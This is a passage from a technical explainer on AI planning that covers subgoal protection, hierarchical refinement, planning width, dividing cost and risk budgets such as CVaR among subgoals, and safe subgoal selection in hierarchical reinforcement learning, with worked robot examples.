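| A onto B | A clear, B clear | A on B | B clear |

B and C are clear at the start. C must be clear to move to the table, and moving B onto C would make "C clear" false, so C has to go to the table first. B must be clear to move onto C, and moving A onto B would make "B clear" false, so A can move onto B only after B is on C. This leaves only one order, which is the three-move plan.

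Protecting completed subgoals can also prevent the agent from finishing. Suppose a robot has put block A on block B, with block C on the table, and must complete the tower by putting B on C. It has to lift A off first, so a rule against undoing subgoals would leave it stuck. Moving A to the table for a moment harms nobody, so the designer should let the robot break this condition as long as it restores it later. However, the robot must not block a fire exit even briefly, because that constraint applies at every moment. The designer therefore needs to label each protected condition to show whether the agent may break it temporarily.

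A planner can protect too many conditions even before it carries out any steps. In *Evaluating the Utility of Goal Protection and Search Strategies in Abstract Planning*, Woods, Yang and Tenenberg give a case in which two steps each make the same condition true for a third, and the only solution runs them one after the other. For example, two deliveries might each leave a door open for a later step. A strict planner protects the link from each delivery to the later step. Because the second delivery sets the same condition again, the planner treats it as interfering with the first and rejects the only solution. Woods and colleagues fix this by requiring only that one of the links survive.

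They then tested this weaker protection on the Tower of Hanoi with three disks. In this puzzle, the agent moves a stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their planner made a rough plan for one disk first and then added the others, and they tried all six orders of disks. With breadth-first search, which examines simpler plans before longer ones, protection reduced the work for five of the six orders. For the sixth, which started with the smallest disk and ended with the largest, the planner hadn't finished after examining 6,000 partial plans, while a planner with no hierarchy needed 379.

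The difference comes from how often each disk moves in the shortest solution, which has seven moves: one for the largest disk, two for the middle one and four for the smallest. A rough plan that moves the largest disk once remains correct as the planner adds moves for the other two disks. A rough plan that moves the smallest disk straight to its final peg has to change, and protection makes it harder to change. Woods and colleagues found that only the fourth alternative for the smallest disk led to a full solution. Protecting a subgoal is therefore useful when the planner has settled the difficult part first, but harmful if the subgoal is an early guess.

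*Evaluating the tradeoffs in partial-order planning algorithms* compares three planners that protect against all threats, some threats or none. Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang (1995), in *Planning as refinement search*, describe the effects of each choice. Stronger protection tends to leave fewer plans to search but makes each one take more computation to process, so the best choice depends on the problem.

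### When the lower level cannot fill in the plan

The Hanoi planner used abstraction, which means making a plan without details and filling them in later. An abstract plan for a robot might be the single step "go from room 1 to room 2". At the next level down, that step becomes "go to the door, open it, go through". If the door is locked and the robot has no key, the planner has to return to the upper level and choose another route.

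In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) define a hierarchy as having this property if, whenever the problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every abstract solution without going back to a higher level. They also give conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly, although a hierarchy may have the property without meeting them.

Small chances of failure at each subgoal can make a whole plan likely to fail. Suppose an abstract plan has ten subgoals and the planner can fill in each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It can fill in the whole plan with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, so it has to try about three abstract plans on average. If it drops a plan at the first subgoal it can't fill in, it attempts about 19 subgoals in all, compared with 10 if none failed. If it could replace only the subgoal that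 failed and keep the others, it would attempt about 11.

A planner that hits a dead end loses only computing time. But in this example, an agent that acts on each subgoal before planning the next would get stuck partway through 65% of its tasks, and it might not be able to go back.

In a longer analysis, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang calculate how much a planner must search when the property fails. In their model, each abstract plan has $B$ possible versions at the next level down, and the planner can refine a given plan by one level with probability $p$. The table gives the search effort for a solution of $\ell$ steps when harder problems get more levels.

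| Chance of refining a plan | Search effort grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| $p = 1$ (the property holds) | $\ell$ |
| $p$ below $1/B$ | $\ell$ |
| $p = 1/B$ | $\ell \log \ell$ |
| $p$ between $1/B$ and 1 | $\ell$, times a factor of roughly $pB$ for each extra level |

Without a hierarchy, the effort grows as $b^{\ell}$, where $b$ is the number of actions to choose from at each step.

The results are worst when $p$, the chance of success, is in the middle of its range. When $p$ is very low, bad plans fail almost at once and waste little of the planner's time. When $p$ is close to 1, there are few bad plans. In between, many plans look promising for several levels before they fail, and the planner has to work through their variations first. Adding another level there can make the search slower.

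The range of $p$ below $1/B$, where search takes little work, is rarely of practical use. An abstract plan usually has many possible versions, so $1/B$ is tiny, and even a hierarchy with a low $p$ almost always lies above it. Bacchus and Yang's experiments with two planners that used abstraction were consistent with this. Abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract plans could be refined, and it sometimes made the search slower in other hierarchies.

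Their model assumes that the planner can fill in each gap in the abstract plan separately. When gaps interact, abstraction can fail to reduce the search, even if every abstract plan can be refined. For example, a 12-step plan with 3 possible actions at each step has 531,441 sequences. If an abstract plan splits it into four independent gaps of three steps, the planner has to consider only 4 × 27 = 108 sequences. If two of the gaps affect each other, the planner has to solve them together, and the total rises to 783. If all four affect each other, the total is again 531,441.

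The order in which a planner takes up difficulties also matters. Bacchus and Yang found that hierarchies usually do better if the chance of refinement rises towards the lower levels, because plans that are going to fail then do so early. Likewise, a planner working through a list of subgoals does better to start with the doubtful ones. If nine out of ten subgoals are certain to work and one has a 35% chance, the planner needs about 12 attempts on average to complete a plan when it fills in the doubtful one first, and about 29 when it leaves that one until last.

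### Measuring how hard a subgoal is

To keep gaps small and separate, a planner needs a way to tell whether a subgoal is easy. Lipovetzky and Geffner introduced one modern measure, width, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, along with a simple search method. The method describes each state by a list of basic facts, such as "A is on B". It searches outwards from the start and drops any state that contains nothing new. At level 1, a state must contain a fact that no earlier state contained. At level 2, a new pair of facts is enough. The width of a problem is, roughly, the lowest level at which this search is guaranteed to find a shortest plan.

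Problems with low width need little search. With 100 possible facts, a level-2 search expands at most 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, states, however long the plan is. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) shows that clearing a given block has width 1 and putting one given block on another has width 2. Building arbitrary towers has no fixed width unless P = NP, which is widely assumed to be false.

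Most subgoals are easy to achieve on their own. Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard planning problems into 37,921 problems with one goal each. On average across the 37 types of problem, about 88% of these single-goal problems needed level 2 or lower. Their search solved 34,627 of them, while breadth-first search solved 8,762. The difficulty of the original problems therefore comes mainly from having to achieve several goals together.

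Serialized Iterated Width (SIW), a planner for full problems, achieves one more goal at a time while keeping those it has already achieved. Before accepting a state, it checks whether the remaining goals look reachable without undoing the achieved ones. The check forbids every action that would undo an achieved goal and ignores any other conditions that the remaining actions would make false. If a goal is unreachable even with this simplification, SIW rejects the state.

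This check handles the Sussman anomaly. SIW rejects the state with A on B and C on the table, because B can't move unless A comes off. It also rejects the state with B on C and C on A, because the agent can't free A without taking B off C. It accepts the state with B on C and C on the table, where A and B are both clear and one more move reaches the goal.

SIW solved all 50 blocks problems in the test set, with plans that averaged 48 steps. A planner that used a standard estimate of the distance to the goal also solved all 50, but its plans averaged 123 steps.

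Passing the check doesn't prove that the goal is reachable, and SIW never backtracks from a state it has accepted. Lipovetzky and Geffner say that it can therefore miss solutions when a problem has dead ends. Their results for two types of problem illustrate this. In NoMystery, a truck delivers packages on limited fuel. All 210 single-goal problems were solvable at level 2, but SIW solved none of the 20 full problems, while the rival planner solved 6. In Floortile, robots paint floor tiles and can't drive over the painted ones. Each single-goal problem needed level 2 at most, but SIW again solved none of the 20 full problems. A robot that takes the nearest tile first can easily trap itself among painted tiles. A designer can infer from low width that the agent can reach a subgoal with little searching, but not what will be possible afterwards.

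### Writing subgoals as rules

Bonet and Geffner describe subgoals with short rules that apply to every problem of a given type, however many objects it contains. They call a set of such rules a sketch. Each rule has a condition and a change that the agent should bring about. For a robot that delivers packages one at a time, a sketch can consist of one rule, in which $u$ is the number of undelivered packages:

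$$\{u>0\}\;\mapsto\;\{u\downarrow\}$$

Under this sketch, if any packages remain undelivered, the next subgoal is to reach a state with fewer of them. The full problem has no fixed width, but each subproblem is a single delivery, which has width 2. The sketch's serialised width is the largest width among its subproblems.

A designer can also write more detailed rules. Bonet and Geffner give four for the same task: move closer to the nearest package, pick it up, move closer to the target, and drop it. Each takes a single action, so the robot doesn't have to search. More detailed rules reduce the computation, but the designer, or a program that learns from small examples, must work out more of the solution in advance.

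These rules include a form of protection. The designer lists the features that matter, and any listed feature that a rule doesn't mention must stay the same. When the task is to clear block X, for instance, the features are whether the gripper is holding a block and how many blocks are above X. One rule is to let go of the held block. It doesn't mention the number of blocks above X, so the agent can't put the block back on that pile. Unlisted features aren't protected, so the one-rule delivery sketch, which counts only packages, would permit a delivery that empties the battery.

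Bonet and Geffner prove that rules prescribing single actions solve every problem of the given type if and only if they allow some action in every non-goal state the agent can reach and never let it return to a state it has already visited. Both conditions are worth checking for any list of subgoals. In the block-clearing example, the agent can't return to an earlier state because the number of blocks above X keeps falling and no rule lets it rise.

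### A procedure for ordering subgoals

Suppose a robot has to tidy a storage bay, mop its floor and lock it. Pallet P belongs in slot 1 and pallet Q in slot 2, but each is in the other's slot. The first step is to list what each subgoal needs and what it changes.

| Subgoal | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| P in slot 1 | Bay open, slot 1 empty | Slot 2 empty | Slot 1 empty |
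| Q in slot 2 | Bay open, slot 2 empty | Slot 1 empty | Slot 2 empty |
| Floor clean | Bay open | Floor clean | Nothing |
| Bay locked | Robot outside | Bay locked | Bay open |

The planner then marks every subgoal that undoes a condition another subgoal needs or one that must hold at the end. Locking the bay undoes a condition the other three subgoals need, so it goes last. The planner also marks where one subgoal supplies what another needs. For example, P can't go into slot 1 until Q has left it, and Q can't go into slot 2 until P has left it.

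The next step is to order the subgoals so that each comes after those that provide what it needs and before those that could undo what it needs. When more than one subgoal could come next, the one most likely to fail goes first. Here the two pallets have no valid order, because each has to wait for the other.

It helps to merge subgoals that wait for each other in this way. The robot can treat "P in slot 1 and Q in slot 2" as one subgoal. It sets P down on the floor, moves Q and then moves P. The changes need to be listed again after merging, because the combined subgoal may have effects that neither part had. Setting P down dirties the floor, so the robot has to mop after the swap. The final order is to swap the pallets, mop the floor and lock the bay.

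It is best to merge as few subgoals as possible, because the planner has to solve each merged group as one larger problem. Merging all of them would restore the original task.

Sometimes two subgoals must be merged even though neither blocks the other's path. Kvarnström (2018), in *Plan-Space Planning / Partial Order Causal Link Planning*, describes a robot that must take two crates from A to B. It can carry both at once but has only enough fuel for two moves between A and B. If it delivers one crate by itself, it can never deliver the other, whether it starts at A or at B. A table of true and false conditions shows this only if the designer includes the fuel needed for the second delivery.

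## Dividing a shared cost limit among subgoals

The robot with two crates had to merge its deliveries because they used the same fuel. A designer can often keep subgoals separate instead by setting how much of the shared limit each may use. The delivery robot may use 12 units of charge on the three legs of its route and needs at least 9 to finish, so the designer has 3 spare units to allocate.

### Four ways to spend 12 units

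| Method | Minutes | Charge used |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of 4 | 21 | 9 |
| Optimised split (5, 3 and 3) | 18 | 11 |
| Running total plus the cost to finish | 18 | 11 |
| Price per unit, below 1.5 minutes | 12 | 15 (over the limit) |
| Price per unit, above 1.5 minutes | 21 | 9 |

Equal shares are the simplest to set because the designer does not need to know anything about the legs. But a fast leg uses 5 units, so the robot cannot drive fast on any leg with a share of 4, even though the total limit allows one fast leg. Equal shares do worse when the legs differ. If one leg needed at least 6 units and the other two needed 3 each, the route would fit the limit exactly, but the robot could not complete the long leg with a share of 4.

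An optimised split chooses the allowances $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ that give the shortest total time:

$$\min_{b_1,b_2,b_3}\; T_1(b_1)+T_2(b_2)+T_3(b_3)\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_1+b_2+b_3\le 12$$

Here $T_i(b_i)$ is the shortest time for leg $i$ on an allowance of $b_i$. For this robot, this time is 7 minutes if the allowance is at least 3 but less than 5, and 4 minutes if it is 5 or more. The best split gives one leg 5 units and the others 3 each. To find this split, the designer needs a forecast of every $T_i$ before the robot sets off.

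With a running total, the robot decides leg by leg. It accepts an option only if

$$c+m\le b,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the option, $m$ is the least cost of finishing the route afterwards, and $b$ is what remains of the limit. A fast first leg costs 5 and leaves two legs that need at least 6, which makes 11, so the robot accepts it. It now has 7 units left. A fast second leg would need 5 + 3 = 8, so the robot drives slowly, and it does the same on the third leg.

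If the values of $c$ and $m$ are correct and $b$ starts out no smaller than the minimum cost of finishing, the robot always has an option that passes the test. The lowest-cost option passes at the first step. Any option that passes leaves at least $m$, so the lowest-cost option at the next step passes too.

The running total also handles uncertain costs better than a fixed split. Suppose a slow leg usually uses 3 units but can use 3.5, and a fast leg usually uses 5 but can use 5.5. A fixed split that covers the worst case needs 5.5 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 12.5 units for one fast leg and two slow ones, which is more than the 12 available, so it allows no fast legs. A robot that keeps a running total must also drive the first leg slowly. But if that leg uses the usual 3 units, the robot has 9 left, and a fast second leg and slow third leg need at most 5.5 + 3.5 = 9. The robot can then finish in 18 minutes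 without risking the reserve.

The running total doesn't reserve the allowance for the leg where it would be most useful. Suppose fast driving saved 2 minutes on the first leg, 4 on the second and 3 on the third. The robot would drive the first leg fast and finish in 19 minutes, when it could have finished in 17 by driving only the second leg fast. A designer can fix this by optimising the split of the remaining limit before each leg and using the running total to check each choice.

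The fourth method penalizes each unit of charge used, as the Lagrangian method does, and chooses the speed for each leg separately. No penalty makes exactly one leg fast here, because driving fast saves the same time on all three legs. The method works better when the savings differ. If fast driving still uses 2 extra units per leg but saves 2, 4 and 3 minutes, any penalty between 1.5 and 2 minutes per unit makes only the second leg fast, and the robot finishes in 17 minutes.

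*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) compared several of these ideas in simulation. Teams of five or ten agents shared one risk budget, and each agent used up some of it by passing close to obstacles. With fixed equal shares, the success rate was zero at every budget. When the planner could move risk allowances between agents during the search, success rates were high and the initial split made almost no difference.

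Two methods of moving risk allowances between agents were tested. The first takes spare allowance from some agents and gives each agent without a feasible path the least it needs. At the tightest budget, it succeeded on 74% of problems on a flat map and 76% in indoor scenes viewed through cameras. The second raises the penalty on risk when the team's total is over the budget and lowers it when the total is under, while keeping the budget as a hard limit. It was more reliable than the first at the tightest budget and found shorter paths at looser ones. Neither is certain to find a workable allocation when one exists. Both share a budget among agents moving at once, but a planner could move allowances between the legs of one robot's route in the same way.

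### Charging only for conflicts

A designer can also penalize only the amount by which the whole plan exceeds its resource limit. Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 12 units, and each unit beyond that adds a penalty of 4 minutes. With two fast legs, the robot uses 13 units and takes 15 minutes, or 19 with the penalty. With three, it uses 15 units and takes 12 minutes, or 24 with the penalty. With one, it takes 18 minutes and has no penalty, so this becomes the best plan. Any penalty above 3 minutes per unit gives the same result, so the designer doesn't have to find an exact value.

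The drawback is that a leg's penalty can't be calculated without knowing how much of the limit the other legs will use. *Temporal Planning using Subgoal Partitioning and Resolution in SGPlan* (Chen, Wah and Hsu, 2006) deals with this by planning one subgoal at a time while holding the plans for the others fixed. The paper uses the method to resolve scheduling conflicts, where two actions must not overlap, but its theory also covers limits like the robot's.

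Their planner, SGPlan, first plans for each subgoal as if the others didn't exist. It then puts the plans together and counts the conflicts. In later rounds it plans for each subgoal $t$ again, this time minimising

$$J+\sum_{k\neq t}\gamma_{tk}\,m_{tk},$$

where $J$ measures the length of the whole plan, $m_{tk}$ is the number of conflicts between the plans for subgoals $t$ and $k$, and $\gamma_{tk}$ is the penalty for each. After a round, it raises $\gamma_{tk}$ in proportion to the conflicts that remain. It stops when there are none, or when the penalties reach a maximum.

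Solving subgoals separately saves a lot of time. On two problems from a planning competition, the underlying planner took more than 1,500 seconds to plan for five subgoals together and less than a second for one. The saving depends on having few conflicts between subgoals. In one airport problem, three planes had to reach their gates, and the solution contained 63 pairs of actions that could not overlap. In 52 of these pairs, both actions belonged to the same plane, so SGPlan could handle them within one subgoal. In most types of competition problem, fewer than 10% of such pairs were conflicts between subgoals after the first round. In the blocks problems, about 25% were, because the actions for different subgoals are closely related.

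Chen and colleagues also tried dividing plans into successive stretches of time, which is closer to how the delivery robot divides its route. This usually made more of the constraints span multiple stretches. If an early stretch ended in the wrong state, the planner had to pass the correction from one stretch to the next and could remain stuck for a long time.

The starting penalty affects the quality of the plan. An early version of SGPlan started at 100 and removed conflicts quickly, in one case eliminating all 14 in a single round. A later version started at zero. On eight example problems that both versions solved, the later version's plans were better by 0.4% to 63%.

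The robot whose fast legs save 2, 4 and 3 minutes shows how this can happen. Suppose all three legs start fast and the robot reconsiders them in order. With a penalty of 100 a unit, it slows the first leg, cutting the total to 13 units, and then the second, cutting it to 11. The third leg stays fast, and the route takes 18 minutes. To reach the 17-minute plan, the robot would have to speed up the second leg and slow down the third together, but it changes only one leg at a time. If the penalty instead rises slowly from zero, the first leg becomes slow when the penalty passes 1 and the third when it passes 3. The second leg, which saves the most time, stays fast, so the robot reaches the 17-minute plan.

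Penalties can also fail completely. On a set of pipeline problems with deadlines, the version with the high starting penalty solved none and the other solved eight. Chen and colleagues found that the lower-level planner sometimes produced the same plan for a subgoal however high the penalty rose, because it didn't search widely enough for alternatives. Penalties set by the upper level work only if the lower level can find another way to reach the subgoal.

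### Why risk does not divide like charge

The examples so far have divided amounts that add up. Expected costs also add up, even when the legs affect one another. Many safety requirements instead concern rare bad outcomes, and those requirements are harder to divide.

Suppose a route has five legs and the robot completes each safely with probability 0.95. If the legs are independent, it completes the whole route safely with probability 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.77. To reach about 0.95 for the route, it needs 0.99 on each leg.

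A designer can divide a limit on the chance of failure among the legs without knowing whether they are independent. The chance that at least one leg fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so a 5% limit can be split into 1% for each of five legs. This can be pessimistic, because if all five legs fail on the same runs, the total chance of failure is at most 1%.

Limits on the size of a cost are harder to divide, because each leg can meet the limit while the whole route fails it. For example, a route might have two independent legs that each incur a cost of 10 with probability 0.04 and otherwise incur none. If the designer requires that the cost exceed zero on no more than 5% of runs, each leg passes, because it incurs a cost on only 4%. But the chance that at least one leg incurs a cost is 1 − 0.96<sup>2</sup>, or 7.84%, so the route fails.

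CVaR at 5%, the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes, works better. For one leg, the worst 5% consists of the 4% of runs that cost 10 and another 1% that cost nothing, so the average is 8. For the two legs together, 0.16% of runs cost 20 and 7.68% cost 10. The worst 5% therefore consists of the 0.16% that cost 20 and another 4.84% that cost 10, so the average is about 10.3.

| | Mean cost | Share of runs with any cost | CVaR at 5% |
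|---|---|---|---|
| One leg | 0.4 | 4% | 8 |
| Both legs, independent | 0.8 | 7.84% | 10.3 |
| Both legs, always failing together | 0.8 | 4% | 16 |

In the last row, a shared cause such as a wet floor makes both legs fail on the same runs. The route then passes the percentile test, even though its bad runs cost 20 instead of 10. CVaR rises to 16, which reflects the greater harm.

The CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. If the designer gives each leg a CVaR limit of 8, the route's CVaR will therefore stay within 16, even if the legs fail together. Gagne and Dayan (2021) point out in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* that the percentile lacks this property. But dividing a CVaR limit can rule out acceptable routes. If the limit for the route were 12 and each leg received 6, the robot would reject both legs, even though their combined CVaR is only 10.3 if they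 fail independently.

Costs that come in lumps need some care in the calculation. A common formula takes the average of all costs at or above the percentile. Here the percentile is zero, so that formula would average every run and give 0.4 for one leg instead of 8. The general formula, for a cost $C$ and a tail fraction $\alpha$, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big).$$

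For one leg the best value of $\nu$ is 0, which gives 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. For the independent pair it is 10, which gives 10 + 0.016 / 0.05 = 10.32.

### When a tail limit is recomputed midway

An agent that reapplies a tail limit partway through a plan may reject the plan even if it met the limit at the start. Gagne and Dayan give an example with rewards, where higher is better. The agent receives a reward of 2 on 90% of runs and reaches a state B on the other 10%. In B, it must choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that yields 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise.

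Suppose the agent wants the best average over the worst 10% of runs. At the start, these are the runs that pass through B. The gamble averages 0.7 on them and the certain option gives 0, so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches B and applies the same 10% rule to the outcomes still possible, it considers only the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes, which all yield −2. The agent now prefers the certain 0 and abandons its plan.

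The two calculations give different results because they cover different runs. The worst 10% of outcomes from B make up only 1% of all runs from the start. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also lists reapplying one risk measure in each period as a source of inconsistent evaluations.

A constraint can leave the agent with no acceptable option. Suppose the worst 10% of outcomes must average at least 0.5. Evaluated from the start, only the gamble meets this requirement. Evaluated from B, the gamble scores −2 and the certain option scores 0, so both fail. Limits on expected cost can cause a similar problem. The coin-tossing robot's expected use is 12 units before the toss, but it rises to 13 if the result requires two fast legs.

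One remedy is to change the tail fraction as the plan proceeds. State B accounts for the entire worst 10% of runs, so an agent that reaches it should average over all the outcomes from there, which again favours the gamble. Another remedy is to apply CVaR at each stage to the next stage's CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that this approach is consistent over time, so the best action depends only on the current state.

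Applying CVaR at every stage can make an agent extremely cautious, because the agent then plans for bad luck every time. For the two independent legs, this method gives 8 + 8 = 16 instead of 10.3. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5.

The tail fraction is hard to adjust correctly when the agent also has to choose its actions. A popular method treats the current fraction as part of the state and works backwards from the end of the task. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can choose an inferior policy, however finely it divides the range of fractions. This can happen because the method finds the best action for each state and fraction separately before working out which states contain the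 worst runs, although the choice of actions affects which runs are worst.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found a deeper limit to this approach. They constructed a problem in which no single policy based on the state and the current fraction is optimal for every starting fraction. They recommend training a policy for the specific risk level the designer cares about.

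Methods that track the cost so far don't have this flaw. Once the designer fixes $\nu$ in the CVaR formula, the agent only has to calculate the expected amount by which the final total exceeds $\nu$. If it tracks its running total, it can calculate this step by step, like any other expected cost, and then repeat the calculation for other values of $\nu$. This takes more computation, because the running total can take many more values than a fraction between 0 and 1.

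### Searching with learned cost distributions

Constrained Search with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (CoSHRL), a method Lu and colleagues published in 2024, applies a cost limit to the whole path without giving each subgoal a share. Its lower level learns what short journeys cost, and its upper level searches for a chain of them that stays within the limit.

The lower level first trains on pairs of nearby points. It receives a reward of −1 for each step, so it learns to take the shortest path between the points. It also learns the probability of each possible cost for a journey, such as a 96% chance of 0 and a 4% chance of 10. This training doesn't use the cost limit, so the designer can change the limit later without retraining.

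The upper level then builds a tree of possible paths outwards from the start. It repeats three operations:

1. It picks a random point within reach of the tree.
2. It looks at the nearby points already in the tree and connects the new point through the one that gives the shortest path from the start, provided that the path passes a cost check.
3. It checks whether any nearby point now has a shorter path through the new one. If so, and if that path passes the cost check, it replaces the old connection.

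When the tree comes close to the goal, the search records the path. It keeps looking for shorter paths until it runs out of rounds, and then the lower level follows the best path point by point.

The cost check uses convolution to combine the cost distributions for all the journeys from the start to the new point. Convolution multiplies the probabilities of every combination of costs and adds up those with the same total. For the two legs in the earlier example, this gives a 92.16% chance of a total cost of 0, a 7.68% chance of 10 and a 0.16% chance of 20. The search then calculates the CVaR of the total cost and rejects the connection if the CVaR exceeds the limit. With a limit of 12, it would accept these two legs, because their CVaR is 10.3.

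This check counts the cost so far but not the minimum cost of finishing. The tree can therefore contain paths that can't reach the goal within the limit, but the agent doesn't move until the search has found a complete path. CoSHRL also calculates the tail only once, from the start, which avoids inconsistent decisions midway. However, the agent doesn't change its path if the early journeys turn out to have high costs. If the designer reran the search partway with the same tail fraction, the problem from state B could return.

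Lu and colleagues give a theorem for the search. As the number of sampled points grows, the best path found approaches the best possible path within the limit with probability 1, and every path that the search returns meets the limit, even if it stops early. The tree has to look for connections within a large enough radius:

$$r_n=\gamma\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/d},\qquad \gamma\ge\Big(2\big(1+\tfrac{1}{d}\big)\,\frac{\mu}{\tau_d}\Big)^{1/d}$$

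Here $n$ is the number of points, $d$ is the dimension of the space, $\mu$ is the volume free of obstacles and $\tau_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The radius shrinks as the tree gains points, but slowly enough to keep them connected.

The theorem assumes that the learned path lengths are exact and that the best path has others close to it that keep clear of obstacles and have nearly the same length and cost. It therefore doesn't cover a best path through a gap too narrow for the search to hit. The theorem guarantees the limit only for the learned costs, so the guarantee applies to the real costs only if the lower level has learned them correctly. The method as a whole also needs a lower level that nearly always reaches the next point.

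### What happened in the maze

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a simulated maze with walls and two hazardous areas. The agent could cross the hazards, at a cost of 1 per step. They set limits of 4, 7 and 10 on the total cost and used the same trained lower level for all three. The agent reached the goal on nearly every run, but exceeded the limit on 4%, 6% and 6% of runs respectively. Because the true cost per step was fixed, these overruns probably came from errors in the learned costs.

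Two single-level constrained learning methods, SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC, had success rates of about zero in the same maze. The goal seems to have been too far away for them. An ordinary goal-conditioned learning agent with no cost limit reached the goal less than 20% of the time.

Lu and colleagues set cost limits of 0, 4 and 8 in a second maze, where the agent navigated by camera images. CoSHRL exceeded these limits on 2%, 4% and 5% of runs, respectively, and reached the goal more than 95% of the time. Two methods without a cost limit exceeded a cost of 8 on more than half of their runs.

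They also made the costs in the first maze random, so that each step in a hazard cost 0, 1 or 2. This time they limited CVaR to 10 for three different tail fractions. A smaller fraction is stricter because it covers only the worst runs.

| Worst fraction limited | Mean cost | CVaR at that fraction | Runs over 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.90 | 8.47 | 16% | 47.83 |
| 50% | 6.68 | 9.20 | 11% | 48.58 |
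| 10% | 6.47 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.60 |

CoSHRL stayed within the limit at the first two settings but exceeded it at the strictest, where the worst 10% of runs had an average cost of 12.11. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so this average covers only about ten and is uncertain. Lu and colleagues attribute the excess to the lower level storing costs as probabilities for a fixed list of values, which cuts off the rarest and largest totals. Compared with the loosest setting, the strictest still more than halved the number of runs with a cost over 10, and it lengthened the average path by less than one step.

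### Routes the search can miss

The tree keeps only one path to each point, the shortest it has found within the limit. This can be the wrong path. Suppose the limit is 7, and the agent can reach a doorway in 20 steps at a cost of 6 or in 26 steps at a cost of 1. Beyond the doorway, every route to the goal costs another 3. The tree keeps the 20-step path because 6 is within the limit, but then can't extend it to the goal because the total would be 9. The 26-step path would have reached the goal at a total cost of 4. If the search finds the shorter path first, it may never find a path to the goal. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem unless the theorem's assumptions exclude such maps.

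Parimi and Williams' later planner avoids this problem. It discards a path to a point only if another path to that point is at least as short and at least as safe, so it would keep both ways to the doorway. However, it adds up expected risks and can't limit CVaR. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, which trains both levels, also limits only the expected cost of the whole episode.

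### Legs that fail together

Convolution is correct only if the costs of the legs are independent. In practice, a wet floor, a worn tyre or a weak battery can raise the cost of every leg of a route at once. In the example with two legs, CoSHRL would calculate a CVaR of 10.3 and accept the route under a limit of 12. If a wet floor caused both failures, the true CVaR would be 16. The maze experiments don't test this, because the simulator drew the cost of each hazardous step separately.

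A designer who suspects a common cause but can't identify it can add the CVaRs of the legs instead of using convolution. The sum here is 16, which is safe however the legs are related, but it would also rule out routes whose legs are independent.

If the designer can identify the cause, the upper level can calculate the costs separately for each condition and combine them. Suppose the floor is wet on 4% of days, and each leg costs 10 on those days and nothing on the others. The route then costs 20 on wet days, which gives the correct CVaR of 16. A robot that can check the floor before it sets off can do better by taking this route on dry days and another on wet days.

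## Learning to set safe subgoals and reach them safely

CoSHRL trains its lower level first and keeps it fixed while the upper level searches. Many hierarchical agents instead train both levels at the same time, and the upper level sets a new subgoal every $k$ steps.

This makes it harder to keep subgoals safe. The upper level can choose any point as a subgoal, including one the lower level can't reach. Suppose a warehouse robot stands beside a rack and its subgoal is on the other side, 1 metre away in a straight line but 30 metres by the aisles. If the lower level's reward depends on straight-line distance, the robot drives up to the rack and stops. Other subgoals are safe places to stand but dangerous to reach, such as a dry spot on the far side of an oil spill.

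### Why training two levels together is unstable

Srivastava and Jerath describe how each level disturbs the other's learning. The lower level has to learn to reach subgoals while the upper level keeps changing which ones it sets, and the upper level has to learn which subgoals are useful while the lower level's ability to reach them keeps changing. The upper level also has less data to learn from. If it sets a subgoal every ten steps, it gets one observation for every ten that the lower level gets.

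Estimates of cost go out of date in the same way. Suppose the lower level takes a careful route to a subgoal early in training, at a cost of 2, and later switches to a faster route that costs 8. The upper level learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If half of the buffer's records for this subgoal come from the careful route and half from the faster one, the average recorded cost is 5. With a limit of 6, the upper level accepts the subgoal, although reaching it now costs 8.

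A common remedy is to relabel failures. If the robot aimed for the far side of the rack and stopped in front of it, the algorithm records the front of the rack as the subgoal. The lower level then looks more consistent than it is, which makes the upper level's training more stable. But *Strict Subgoal Execution*, a method presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, starts from the observation that relabelling often fails to correct infeasible subgoals. In the rack example, the relabelled record no longer shows that the far side was out of reach.

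### Keeping subgoals within a few steps

One way to avoid unreachable subgoals is to allow only nearby ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method for this called HRAC. They define the distance $d_{\mathrm{st}}(s,g)$ as the number of steps that the quickest policy needs, on average, to get from state $s$ to subgoal $g$. The upper level should then choose only from the subgoals within $k$ steps:

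$$\mathcal{G}_A(s,k)=\{\,g : d_{\mathrm{st}}(s,g)\le k\,\}$$

The far side of the rack is a long way off by this measure, though only a metre away in a straight line.

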